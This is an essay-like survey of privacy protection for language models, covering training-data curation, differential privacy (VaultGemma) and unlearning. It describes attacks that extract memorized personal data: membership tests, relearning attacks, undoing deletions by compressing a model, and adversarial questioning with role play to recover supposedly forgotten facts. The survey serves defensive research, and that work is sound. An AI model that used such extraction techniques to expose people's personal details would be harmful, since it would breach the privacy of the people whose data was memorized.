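The more copies there are of a person's data, the more likely a detector is to miss at least one. If the detector has a 1% chance of missing each copy of Hanne's phone number, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the four reposts is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Including the original post raises the chance to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. For somebody whose number is on 200 pages, it is about 87%.

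The misses are probably not independent, because the same software processes much the same words each time. If the five copies are identical, a tagger that misses the number in one will usually miss it in all of them. In the extreme case, where it always does, the chance of any miss falls from 4.9% to 1%, but every miss leaves all five copies in the data. If five copies leak 125 times as much as one, as the curve from Kandpal and colleagues would suggest, Hanne's expected exposure is about 22 times higher than with independent misses. Deduplicating the data before masking it solves most of this problem, as long as the copies match.

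Misses also cluster by person, because a tagger that does not recognise somebody's name will expose that person on page after page. Uppala scored Privacy Filter on a combination of recall and precision, and found that it averaged 0.78 for e-mail addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names. At finding people's names in encyclopedia-style text, it scored 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. The tool was not built for such text, so the English score is low too, but the gap between languages is still large.

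Detection tools also miss details written in unusual ways. In *REDACT*, Presidio found 2% of partial details and 7% of disguised ones. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter can miss uncommon identifiers. These may be the worst to miss, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that stopping training early helped least with rare, unpredictable details. Ten million identifiers that a tool missed could therefore be more dangerous than ten million chosen at random.

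### Rewriting and synthetic text

A developer can replace a personal detail with a realistic fake instead of masking it. *LLM-PBE* (2024) describes swapping each name for a random one, which keeps sentences natural. Using fakes also partly protects the details that the detector missed, because someone who extracts a phone number cannot easily tell whether it is real. But a made-up number may belong to a real person.

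Replacing personal details with fakes protects only the details that the detector finds. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) compared several ways of generating fakes and noted that all of them were limited by the recall of the detector they used. Privacy Filter's recall was 63% on the small set of test sentences supplied with it. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) uses a language model to make the substitutions and also measures privacy by the share of known personal details that the process removes.

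A more thorough approach is to have a language model rewrite whole documents, or invent patients and write posts for them. That could remove the identifying combination of age, drug and town that masking leaves behind. But the model might drop the unusual side effect that made Hanne's post worth reading, or add one that nobody had. It may also have memorized personal data from its own training, in which case the developer has to check the synthetic text as well.

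### What was left in CommonPool

CommonPool is an example of data cleaned at full scale on a research budget. Its curators filtered out sexual and toxic material, blurred faces and warned that sensitive data probably remained. Hong and colleagues examined a random sample of 12.8 million items, a thousandth of the dataset.

A keyword search of the sample found 3,770 possible résumés and cover letters. After removing broken links, fakes and illegible images, the researchers had 805, and they could match 168 of these to a real person through sources such as LinkedIn. Scaling up those 168 gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such documents in the full dataset, and the true number is probably higher because the search missed some. Some résumés gave home addresses, disabilities or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The sample also contained images of credit cards, passports and driving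 licences.

Researchers traced one image of a US Social Security number to a social media account in its holder's name. The copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting the original would have made no difference.

Face blurring worked better but still left many faces visible. In the curators' own tests, their free face detector found 91% of faces, compared with 94% for a commercial one from Amazon. Hong and colleagues estimate that the free detector missed real faces in at least 100 million images. The blurring hardly affected the performance of models trained on the images. However, users can switch it off, and the published list of face positions makes it easier for anyone to extract the faces.

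Defenders of curation can fairly object that CommonPool was only lightly cleaned, since the privacy measures that Hong and colleagues describe did not mask captions or the text inside images. CommonPool is still good evidence about the public datasets that many developers start from, but we can infer little from it about what a determined company could do.

### Identification from context

Even with her name and number masked, Hanne's post reveals her gender, age and town, the drug she takes and the year she stopped driving. Lukas and colleagues cite estimates that gender, birth date and postcode together identify between 63% and 87% of Americans. They knew of no public tagger that marked descriptive details such as a person's appearance.

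Curators could also mask these details, or blur them by replacing a birth date with a decade. That helps, but no list of categories is enough. *RedactionBench* points out that the same fact can be harmless in one context and revealing in another. Knowing that Hanne lives in a city of two million people reveals little about her, but knowing her village may identify her. And if a curator masked every age, place and date in medical text, a model could learn little about medicine from what remained.

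### Removing some people's data can expose others

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that when they removed the examples an image classifier had memorized most strongly and retrained it, the new model memorized others. They called this the privacy onion effect, because each layer removed exposes another. Borkar and colleagues found the same effect in language models.

In one experiment, researchers inserted e-mail addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets from the web and recorded the addresses it produced. After removing those addresses from the data, they fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the test. The model now produced addresses that it had not produced before. The researchers had to go through four rounds before the same prompts produced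 no addresses. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Chance differences between training runs do not explain this, because five new models trained on the full data exposed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a removal. The newly exposed addresses had been close to extraction from the start, since they were already easier for the first model to predict than addresses that never leaked.

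This is a problem for anyone who handles deletion requests one at a time, and a developer should test again after each batch. I think it is a much weaker objection to cleaning the data thoroughly before training. In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses. With random sampling, the model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57, and the one trained on all of them leaked 283. Adding addresses also increased leakage of those already in the data, by as much as 7.5 times.

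Similar addresses seem to reinforce one another. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that became extractable only after the model trained on later text. When they removed text containing matching names from that later training, only 10 remained extractable. Removing most people's data should therefore protect the few whose data remains, although removing a little may expose someone new.

### Public figures and useful knowledge

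A model trained on text without any names could not answer the question of who governs France. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* acknowledges that some tasks, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up, depend on memorization. Names of well-known people are also common. Hong and colleagues found celebrities mentioned in about 113,000 of their 12.8 million samples.

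Developers don't have to remove everyone's personal data. OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to leave public information in place, and a curator could also use a list of exceptions. To find celebrities, Hong and colleagues used a list of 48,000 living people whose Wikipedia biographies exist in at least 15 languages. A rule like that would keep presidents and film stars but mask most local councillors, scientists and judges, even though people have good reasons to ask about them. A looser rule would also keep people who were in the news once, perhaps as the victim of a crime. Any rule will misclassify some people, and many will become public figures or stop being public figures during their lives.

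### Requests that arrive after training

Curation cannot fix a model that has already been trained. If Hanne learns next year that a chatbot gives out her number, the developer can delete her post from the dataset and block her details from future collections, but the only sure remedy for the current model is still retraining. King and Saade hope that retraining will become cheaper. A developer who kept the dataset clean and searchable would at least know what to leave out when retraining.

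Even the next model will stay free of her number only if everyone who trains it further is equally careful, because fine-tuning it on another copy of the post would put the number back.

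## The case for training with a mathematical privacy guarantee

Curation protects only the details that a person or a program finds. Differential privacy (DP) also protects the ones they miss, because it changes the training procedure to tightly limit how much any single piece of text can affect the finished model, whatever the text contains.

Defenders of this approach argue that tests are weak evidence of privacy. A failed extraction attempt may mean only that the attack was too weak, and an attacker who has the weights can wait for a better one. They therefore trust only a proof that covers every possible attack, including future ones. Differential privacy (DP) is the only guarantee of this kind that researchers have developed far enough to use in training a whole language model.

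### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced DP in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra unit, such as a document. A training procedure M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outcomes:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

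Under this guarantee, adding or removing one document can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon, often called the privacy budget) means stronger protection. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and 2,981 at ε = 8.

The δ (delta) allows for rare failures. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives the extreme example of a training run in which all the random noise happens to be close to zero, which would leave the data about as exposed as ordinary training does. Developers therefore choose a tiny δ.

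An outcome can be anything that depends on the finished weights, including what an attacker concludes after years of work on them. Suppose Hanne's phone number has eight random digits and only her post reveals it. If a model never trained on the post, an attacker has a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing the number on the first try. If the model trained on one copy of the post at ε = 2, the chance is at most 7.4 in 100 million, plus δ. This limit stays the same even if the attacker sends unlimited queries or fine-tunes the model first.

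The limit gives less protection when an attacker has fewer possibilities to choose from. Someone who gives even odds that a document was in the training data could become up to 88% sure at ε = 2, and up to 99.97% sure at ε = 8. Real attacks usually fall well short of these maximums.

DP also limits only the difference that one unit makes. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) argues that this does not limit extraction itself, since a model trained with DP can still output text from its training data if the text is easy to predict or appears in many other documents. For the same reason, a privately trained model can learn from thousands of patients what Hanne's drug usually treats.

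### How DP training works

In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient for each batch of texts. This is a list of numbers, one per weight, that determines how to adjust the weights so that the texts become more probable. The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), works like this:

1. Choose each batch at random, so that every unit has the same small chance of being in it.
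2. Compute a separate gradient for each unit in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. With a limit of 1, a bland post whose gradient has length 0.8 is unaffected, while Hanne's post, with its unpredictable digits, might have a gradient of length 40 and shrink to a fortieth of that.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every number in the total, divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.
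5. Keep account of the privacy loss. Each step reveals a little about the data, and a program called an accountant works out the ε for the whole run at a chosen δ.

In symbols, close to those of Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, the private gradient for a batch of size B is

(1/B) · (c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + c_B g_B + σCz)

Here each g is one unit's gradient, each c is the factor that clips it, z is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the amount of noise.

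Clipping limits how much one unit can change the weights, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size. The noise obscures the effect of a phone number that appears in only one text, but the model still learns grammar because hundreds of thousands of texts change the weights in the same direction and their effects add up.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) found in *VaultGemma* that a developer using differential privacy should train a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. They also found that weakening the privacy guarantee, by raising ε, helps less and less unless the developer also adds computing power or data. Tuning is expensive too, because in large models the noise added for privacy is bigger than the useful signal, and settings that work on a small model stop working on a larger one. Wang and colleagues derived rules for carrying the learning rate, an important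 setting, from small models to large ones.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter open-weight model it had trained with differential privacy from the start. Google called it the largest such model, and no larger one seems to have appeared since.

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. *VaultGemma* (2025) explains that the developers packed short documents together into one sequence and split long ones across several. The training data was the 13-trillion-token dataset used for Gemma 2 27B, or roughly 13 billion sequences. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch, so a given sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch. This adds to the protection because an attacker cannot tell which steps the sequence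 influenced.

The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
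| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. That seems fair on average, though GPT-2 is well ahead on HellaSwag. The largest gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is in general knowledge, which makes sense because it is hard to learn a fact from only a few texts under differential privacy.

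VaultGemma's developers also ran the standard extraction test on about a million training samples, counting both exact matches and near matches (within a 10% edit distance). They detected memorization in every ordinary Gemma model they tested, but found no matches of either kind for VaultGemma. A failed attack is usually weak evidence on its own, but this result is consistent with the model's proven privacy guarantee.

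### Five copies of one post

Sinha and McKenna say the guarantee means that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". This slightly overstates the guarantee, since ε = 2 allows a sevenfold change in probability. They add that the model can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. A developer wants this for the capital of France, but it also applies to Hanne's phone number if enough websites copy it.

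DP still gives some protection to a group of units, but the protection weakens quickly as the group grows. Removing one sequence changes a probability by a factor of at most e², so removing k sequences changes it by a factor of at most e^(2k). The table applies this bound to an attacker's single best guess at Hanne's eight-digit number. It includes δ, which also grows with k but remains negligible in these cases.

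| Sequences containing the number | Largest factor at ε = 2 | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 | e² ≈ 7.4 | 1 in 13.5 million |
| 4 | e⁸ ≈ 2,980 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 5 | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 7 | e¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 million | 1 in 83 |
| 10 | e²⁰ ≈ 485 million | no limit |

The four reposts alone raise the factor from 7.4 to 2,980, and adding the original post raises it to 22,000. With ten sequences, the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The real risk is probably far below these upper bounds, but anyone who counts on that is relying on tests rather than the guarantee.

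Deduplication works well with DP, since reducing the five copies to one would bring the factor back to 7.4. But developers commonly repeat documents from sources they consider good. For VaultGemma, they sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and *VaultGemma* specifies that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. A post that appears only once on the web could therefore count as seven sequences, for which the table gives a factor of about 1.2 million.

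A developer could add more noise instead. Limiting the combined effect of five sequences to a factor of e² would require ε = 0.4 for each sequence, and protecting somebody whose number is on 200 pages to the same degree would require ε = 0.01. The added noise would make the model worse at everything, and the developer would have to know the largest number of sequences about any one person.

### Protecting a whole person

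The obvious remedy is to make the person the privacy unit. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) did this by comparing datasets that differ in all of one user's data. It rejected the conversion used in the table above, from a guarantee for single examples to one for users, because the privacy loss would be "prohibitive". DP-SGD can protect users directly by combining each user's texts into one contribution and clipping it.

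User-level differential privacy works where records are linked to accounts, such as chat logs or messages typed on a phone. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) recommends it for fine-tuning because protecting single records gives the least protection to the people with the most records. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system for learning from data on many people's devices, with privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify. This is important because nobody can confirm an ε by inspecting the model's weights.

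Web text has no such accounts. Hanne's five copies are on five sites, and strangers or software posted four of them. To treat them as one unit, the developer would have to work out whom every passage in 13 trillion tokens is about, including passages that use a nickname or no name, and distinguish Hanne from others with the same name. The name detectors described earlier are not nearly good enough for this. Success would also produce an index of everything the web contains about each living person, which would itself be a serious privacy risk.

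Even reliable accounts identify only who wrote a text, not the people it mentions. If Hanne's sister, her employer and two friends all mention her epilepsy in their own chats, protecting each user separately still leaves the fact in four users' data. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) makes this its central objection, noting that private information can concern people who contributed no data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide that favours user-level protection, acknowledges that such protection cannot always stop a secret from leaking.

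An ε therefore means little without its privacy unit. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists several other factors to check and common mistakes in implementing the mathematics.

### More false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that models trained with differential privacy tend to make something up when they cannot learn a rare fact. Ideally, they would leave the fact out.

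Researchers asked models to write encyclopedia articles, then used another language model to measure the percentage of claims in each article that were correct according to Wikipedia. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5, Gemma 3 scored 50.4, and Gemma 2, which has twice as many weights as VaultGemma but trained on the same data mixture, scored 50.3. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2 and Gemma 3 scored 51.9. GPT-2 scored 39.1 on science topics, almost the same as VaultGemma, even though the Wikipedia articles on those topics were all written after GPT-2's release and VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

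Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. GPT-J was fine-tuned on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products newer than anything in its original training data. Its score on AI topics was 37.7 without differential privacy, 33.8 at ε = 16 and 31.6 at ε = 8. It had scored 32.9 before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it gained nothing measurable from the new articles. Human checkers also found more unsupported claims in the articles the private model wrote. Knowledge from the original training was largely unaffected.

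The likely cause is that noise spreads the model's predictions over more tokens. An ordinary model might give most of the probability to the correct year, whereas a private one divides more of it among plausible wrong years and so is more likely to output one of them. To test how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it, Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place. At ε = 30, the model needed 60 repetitions of a fact in each of 15 passes through the data, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 or lower, it learned none of the facts even after 900 repetitions.

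Those thresholds come from a small experiment and do not apply to large-scale training. VaultGemma, trained on vastly more data with bigger batches, has clearly learned many facts at ε = 2. But the pattern is a problem for privacy as well as accuracy, because a privately trained model asked about Hanne's health is less likely to reveal her epilepsy but may be more likely to attribute some other illness to her. Training a model to express uncertainty might help, but Ramesh and colleagues did not test this.

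### Private fine-tuning

Most developers who use differential privacy (DP) apply it only when fine-tuning on sensitive records. They start with a model that somebody else trained on web text without DP. That model has already learned grammar and general knowledge, so it only needs to learn what is specific to the task from the sensitive records.

Pretraining without DP can make a private model much more accurate. In one image-recognition test that Tramèr and colleagues cite, the best private model trained from scratch was about 39% accurate at ε = 8. A model first trained on 4 billion web images without DP reached 86.8% at ε = 1, a much stronger privacy guarantee. *Differentially private deep learning can be effective with self-supervised models*, a survey of early results, reports that larger and better starting models also improved private fine-tuning, for text as well as images.

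The protection this gives in practice depends on ε and on the attacker. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran membership tests on models they had fine-tuned on six datasets. Without DP, their strongest test was almost perfect, with an average AUC of at least 0.98. At ε = 8, it still averaged 0.73 on data unlike the original training text and 0.78 on data that resembled it. That test used a second model fine-tuned in the same way on similar records, which few attackers would have. A simpler test that compared the fine-tuned model with the public starting model averaged only 0.51 and 0.55, respectively.

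The similarity effect is awkward for developers because a starting model trained on similar text is also the most useful. Leakage also depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, usually leaked less for the same usefulness. On a dataset of computer code at ε = 8, LoRA and full fine-tuning predicted the text equally well, but the strongest test had an AUC of 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning.

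Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1. Their planted test strings support a low value, because at ε = 0.1 the strings ranked about where chance would put them. Their membership results at that level are harder to interpret, because some AUC scores were as high as 0.80, while a correct guarantee of ε = 0.1 limits AUC to about 0.525. The set-up of the test probably explains this. For instance, the records inside and outside the fine-tuning data may have differed in some other way. The results at ε = 8 are consistent with the guarantee, which at that level is weak enough to permit an almost perfect test. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports that an attacker who tampers with training can extract records even at noise levels that leave a model useful. A guarantee with a large enough ε would also permit such extraction.

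### Whether such a model is private

In a paper that won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tramèr and colleagues object to calling a model private when the guarantee covers only its fine-tuning data. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with a very strong guarantee, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², and tells users that the model preserves privacy. A user called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model fills in the correct number. The company replies that it kept its promise, because the number came from the web text used to train GPT-2 originally. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had in fact memorized his phone number, fax number and addresses.

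Private fine-tuning does not protect the data from the original training or erase what the model memorized from it. When Marek and colleagues counted the passages their models had memorized from that data, the number usually stayed above 460 after private fine-tuning, and the most favourable method lowered it only to about 430.

People who fine-tune with differential privacy could answer that Peter's number was already public. Tramèr and colleagues reply that people publish personal details for a particular purpose, and that often someone else publishes them. GPT-2's training data also included a long log of a private group chat whose participants probably did not know it was recorded. Tramèr and colleagues worry that people who see a "private" model reveal such things will lose trust in differential privacy where it does protect them, such as in the US census.

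Tramèr and colleagues also make two practical objections. Many tests of private fine-tuning use "sensitive" data that closely resembles the public data, so good results may not carry over to hospital records. And the best models are too large to run on a phone, so people have to send their data to a company's servers to use them. Both objections have since weakened. Later work, which they acknowledge, got good results on chest X-rays but did not measure how much the public data had helped. Capable small models have also appeared.

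The best defence of private fine-tuning claims only that it protects a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction, which is the goal Sinha (2026) sets in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. A hospital that adapts a model to its patients' records did not choose what the original developer collected, but without differential privacy it would expose its own patients too. If Hanne is a patient there, the method protects her hospital record, but her forum post stays as exposed as before.

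Most of this dispute is about the label, and a hospital could settle its part by stating which data the guarantee covers, but Peter W. would still be unprotected. *VaultGemma* supports the objection, warning that private fine-tuning alone can create "a false sense of security". A hospital could get a guarantee for both the pretraining data and its own data by privately fine-tuning the VaultGemma model, but it would have to accept a much weaker model.

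### Guarantees against extraction alone

Some researchers have tried to avoid the drawbacks of differential privacy by offering a weaker guarantee. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) combines the predictions of two models to generate each token. If at least one model never trained on a secret, a combination that stays close to both models' predictions should not reveal it.

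An older version of this method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each token and scales the results up so that they total 100%. Suppose the next token is a digit of Hanne's phone number. One model has memorized the number and gives the correct digit 91% and each of the other nine 1%. The second model gives each of the ten digits 10%. The lower values are 10% for the correct digit and 1% for each of the rest, so after scaling the correct digit still gets 53%. If the same were true for all eight digits, the combined model would produce the full number about once in 170 attempts.

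Segal and colleagues first divide each probability by the typical (geometric mean) probability in the same model, so that one memorized token does not distort the others. In this example, the correct digit then has a probability of about 15%, and the full number would appear about once in 4 million attempts. They also reset all but a few token preferences to those of the model before fine-tuning. They report strong protection against extraction attacks, including new ones that broke older methods of this type, with no visible loss of quality. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also protects only a model's outputs and adds noise based on how much a group of models disagree.

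These methods have considerable drawbacks. The protection proposed by Segal and colleagues depends on one of the models being safe, so if copies of Hanne's post reached the training data of both, it fails in much the same way as DP does with repeated sequences. Running several models for every token also takes a lot of computation. Because the guarantee covers only the combined output, anyone who gets hold of the separate models can query the one that memorized her number.

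## The case for removing personal data from a finished model

People usually discover that a model has their data only after it is in use, when it is too late to curate its training data or train it with differential privacy. If strangers call Hanne because a chatbot gave out her number, she will want the developer to fix that model, since a promise to fix the next one won't stop the calls. Other people will make similar requests over many years, and European law gives them a right to erasure. Retraining a large model for each request is unaffordable, so supporters of unlearning argue that developers must be able to remove personal data from a finished model.

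Finding the personal data is also easier for unlearning than for curation. A curator has to recognise personal data about millions of unknown people, while a developer who receives Hanne's request knows her name, her number and roughly what the post contains.

### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning produces weights that the deleted data has not influenced. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch without that data. A developer can save work by dividing the training data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' predictions. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

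Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot add sharding afterwards to a model such as Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, and that even building it in from the start is very expensive at that scale. The savings also disappear quickly when a person's data is in several shards. With 20 shards and copies assigned at random, Hanne's five copies would be in four or five shards on average. If 20 people with five copies each asked for deletion, the developer would have to retrain nearly all 20 models. Collecting requests and retraining once per batch costs less, but Hanne's number stays in the model until the next batch.

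### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves roughly as if the developer had retrained it. This is far cheaper, but for large language models it comes without a guarantee. The most basic method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse:

1. Collect the text to forget, here the copies of Hanne's post, and a sample of other text that the model should still predict well.
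2. Compute the gradient for the text to forget, as in ordinary training.
3. Move the weights in the opposite direction, so that the actual next tokens become less probable.
4. Train normally on the other text to limit the damage.
5. Repeat until the model no longer outputs the post.

The fourth step matters because gradient ascent can always push a probability lower, so it has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tried gradient ascent without that step. The model scored zero on questions about both the news stories it was supposed to forget and the ones it was supposed to remember.

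Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less as it succeeds. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and calculates *r*, the probability that the current model gives a text divided by the probability that the original gave it. Training then minimises the following quantity, averaged over the text to forget. It is a simplified form of the formula in Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*:

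(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

At the start *r* is 1, and NPO pushes the weights as hard as gradient ascent does. If the setting β is 1, this push falls to about 2% of its initial strength once Hanne's post is a hundredth as probable as it was at the start. Developers usually combine NPO with normal training on other text.

Model editing targets a single fact. The developer looks for the weights that most affect the answer to a question such as "What is Hanne's phone number?" and changes them so that the model answers differently. This is quick, but the developer has to choose a new answer, and the edit may not work when the question is worded differently.

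### Testing whether the data is gone

A model can stop giving out a fact while its weights still encode it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a strict definition of removal: if Hanne's number had been different, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the number, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

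No one can directly calculate how much information remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so researchers devised a test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of events in the twentieth century. They then retrained it on 628 of those facts and tested it on 157 others. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any improvement on those 157 should come from information still in the weights.

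Researchers tried three unlearning methods on facts that a model had learned in its original training, then retrained it. Its accuracy was at least 88% of what the original model achieved with the same retraining. The questions were multiple choice, so correct guesses inflate this figure a little, but most of the supposedly deleted knowledge was clearly still there.

Unlearning worked better on facts that the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on the birthdays of invented people and then tried to remove them. For two of the three methods, including gradient ascent with normal training on other text, recovery was below 35%. That is close to guessing, since a model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31%. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient records might have more success with unlearning than a developer trying to remove a web page from the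 original training data. But this was only one dataset, and the result also means that tests on freshly fine-tuned facts can make an unlearning method look more reliable than it is.

An individual's request differs from these tests because the developer wants the model to forget one person and remember others like them. Deeb and Roger approximated this by building a model that hid some invented birthdays but not others, while ensuring that the hidden ones stayed in its weights. Their retraining attack raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so hiding facts person by person did not defeat the attack.

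### Undoing a deletion by compressing the model

Zhang and colleagues found that compressing a model can bring back deleted data, even when nobody is trying to recover it. People often compress a model to fit on a laptop by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the compression program rounds each weight to the nearest one.

In their worked example, the largest weight is 200 and the 4-bit values are 25 apart, so any weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 5, the rounding would cancel the change. With 8 bits, the change would survive because the values are only about 1.6 apart. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid harming the rest of the model, so rounding can cancel them.

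On average, the methods that protected the model's other abilities left it with 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. Compressing the model to 4 bits raised that average to 83%, while compressing it to 8 bits made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy that makes larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the text to be forgotten. They scored how closely compressed models' continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels matched the originals, on a scale of 0 to 100. The remedy reduced the score from 66 to 0 for one version of NPO and from 76 to 16 for one version of gradient ascent. A model that had never trained on the novels scored 14. But with another version of gradient ascent, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35 to almost 0.

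### Relearning from harmless text

Many researchers test unlearning by fine-tuning the model on the deleted text and measuring how fast it relearns. This is not a realistic threat to Hanne's privacy, because anyone who has her post already has her number. A greater risk is that fine-tuning on other text happens to restore the number.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* using TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They made a model forget ten authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets. The first contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the deleted questions. The second dataset was consistently better at restoring the forgotten names, even though the first contained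 those names. In one test of gradient ascent, the first dataset restored nothing after many training steps, while the second needed only a few.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer list could conceivably restore Hanne's number this way, if the entries resemble her signature on the forum. Yoon and colleagues recommend rewriting the text to be forgotten in many sentence structures before unlearning it. In their experiments, this consistently reduced relearning and made the model forget faster.

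Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and across many texts these lists vary mostly along a few directions. Unlearning changes the model mainly along those directions. Other texts share them, so further training on related text quickly reverses the change. They estimate that *T* steps of relearning undo the following share of the change along a direction:

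1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² measures how much the lists vary along that direction, and c is a constant. Restoring a direction with a hundredth of the variation takes a hundred times as many steps, so Xiao and colleagues apply unlearning along the directions with little variation.

They tested this using Deeb and Roger's retraining attack and multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, on which guessing would score about 25%. RMU, the first method in the table, scrambles the model's internal calculations when it processes the text it is meant to forget.

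| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | not applicable |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with the new technique | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| Best earlier combination | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Best earlier combination with the new technique | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The new technique hardly helped RMU, but when Xiao and colleagues added it to the best earlier combination of methods, accuracy after the attack fell from 37.2% to 31.6%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. This is an impressive result, but the attack had a limited budget, and the deleted material was technical knowledge, which may behave differently from a phone number in five forum posts.

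### Persistent questioning

Someone who can't fine-tune the model can still try to extract forgotten information through carefully designed questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) had a second language model write questions about two TOFU authors whom a 3-billion-parameter model had supposedly forgotten. The second model used eight approaches, such as role play and multiple choice, and revised the questions that failed. Across four unlearning methods, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the answers leaked forgotten information, compared with 87.5% for a model without unlearning.

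Several of these methods had looked nearly perfect on standard tests with straightforward questions. Translating those questions into seven other languages also produced leaks only 2.95% of the time. Unlearning therefore seems to protect personal data much better against simple questions than against persistent attempts to extract it.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Gupta and colleagues used only 40 underlying questions and some leaks may have been lucky guesses. A language model also judged the answers and counted partial leaks. When people checked ten of its decisions, they agreed with seven. But a persistent user of a public chatbot could attempt this kind of attack without having the weights.

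### Comparing the model before and after deletion

Exact unlearning defeats all of these attacks on the new model, because the deleted text never influenced its weights. However, *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who also has access to the old model can compare the two to recover deleted text. The models differ mainly because of that text, so a token is probably part of it if the old model assigns it a much higher probability than the new one does.

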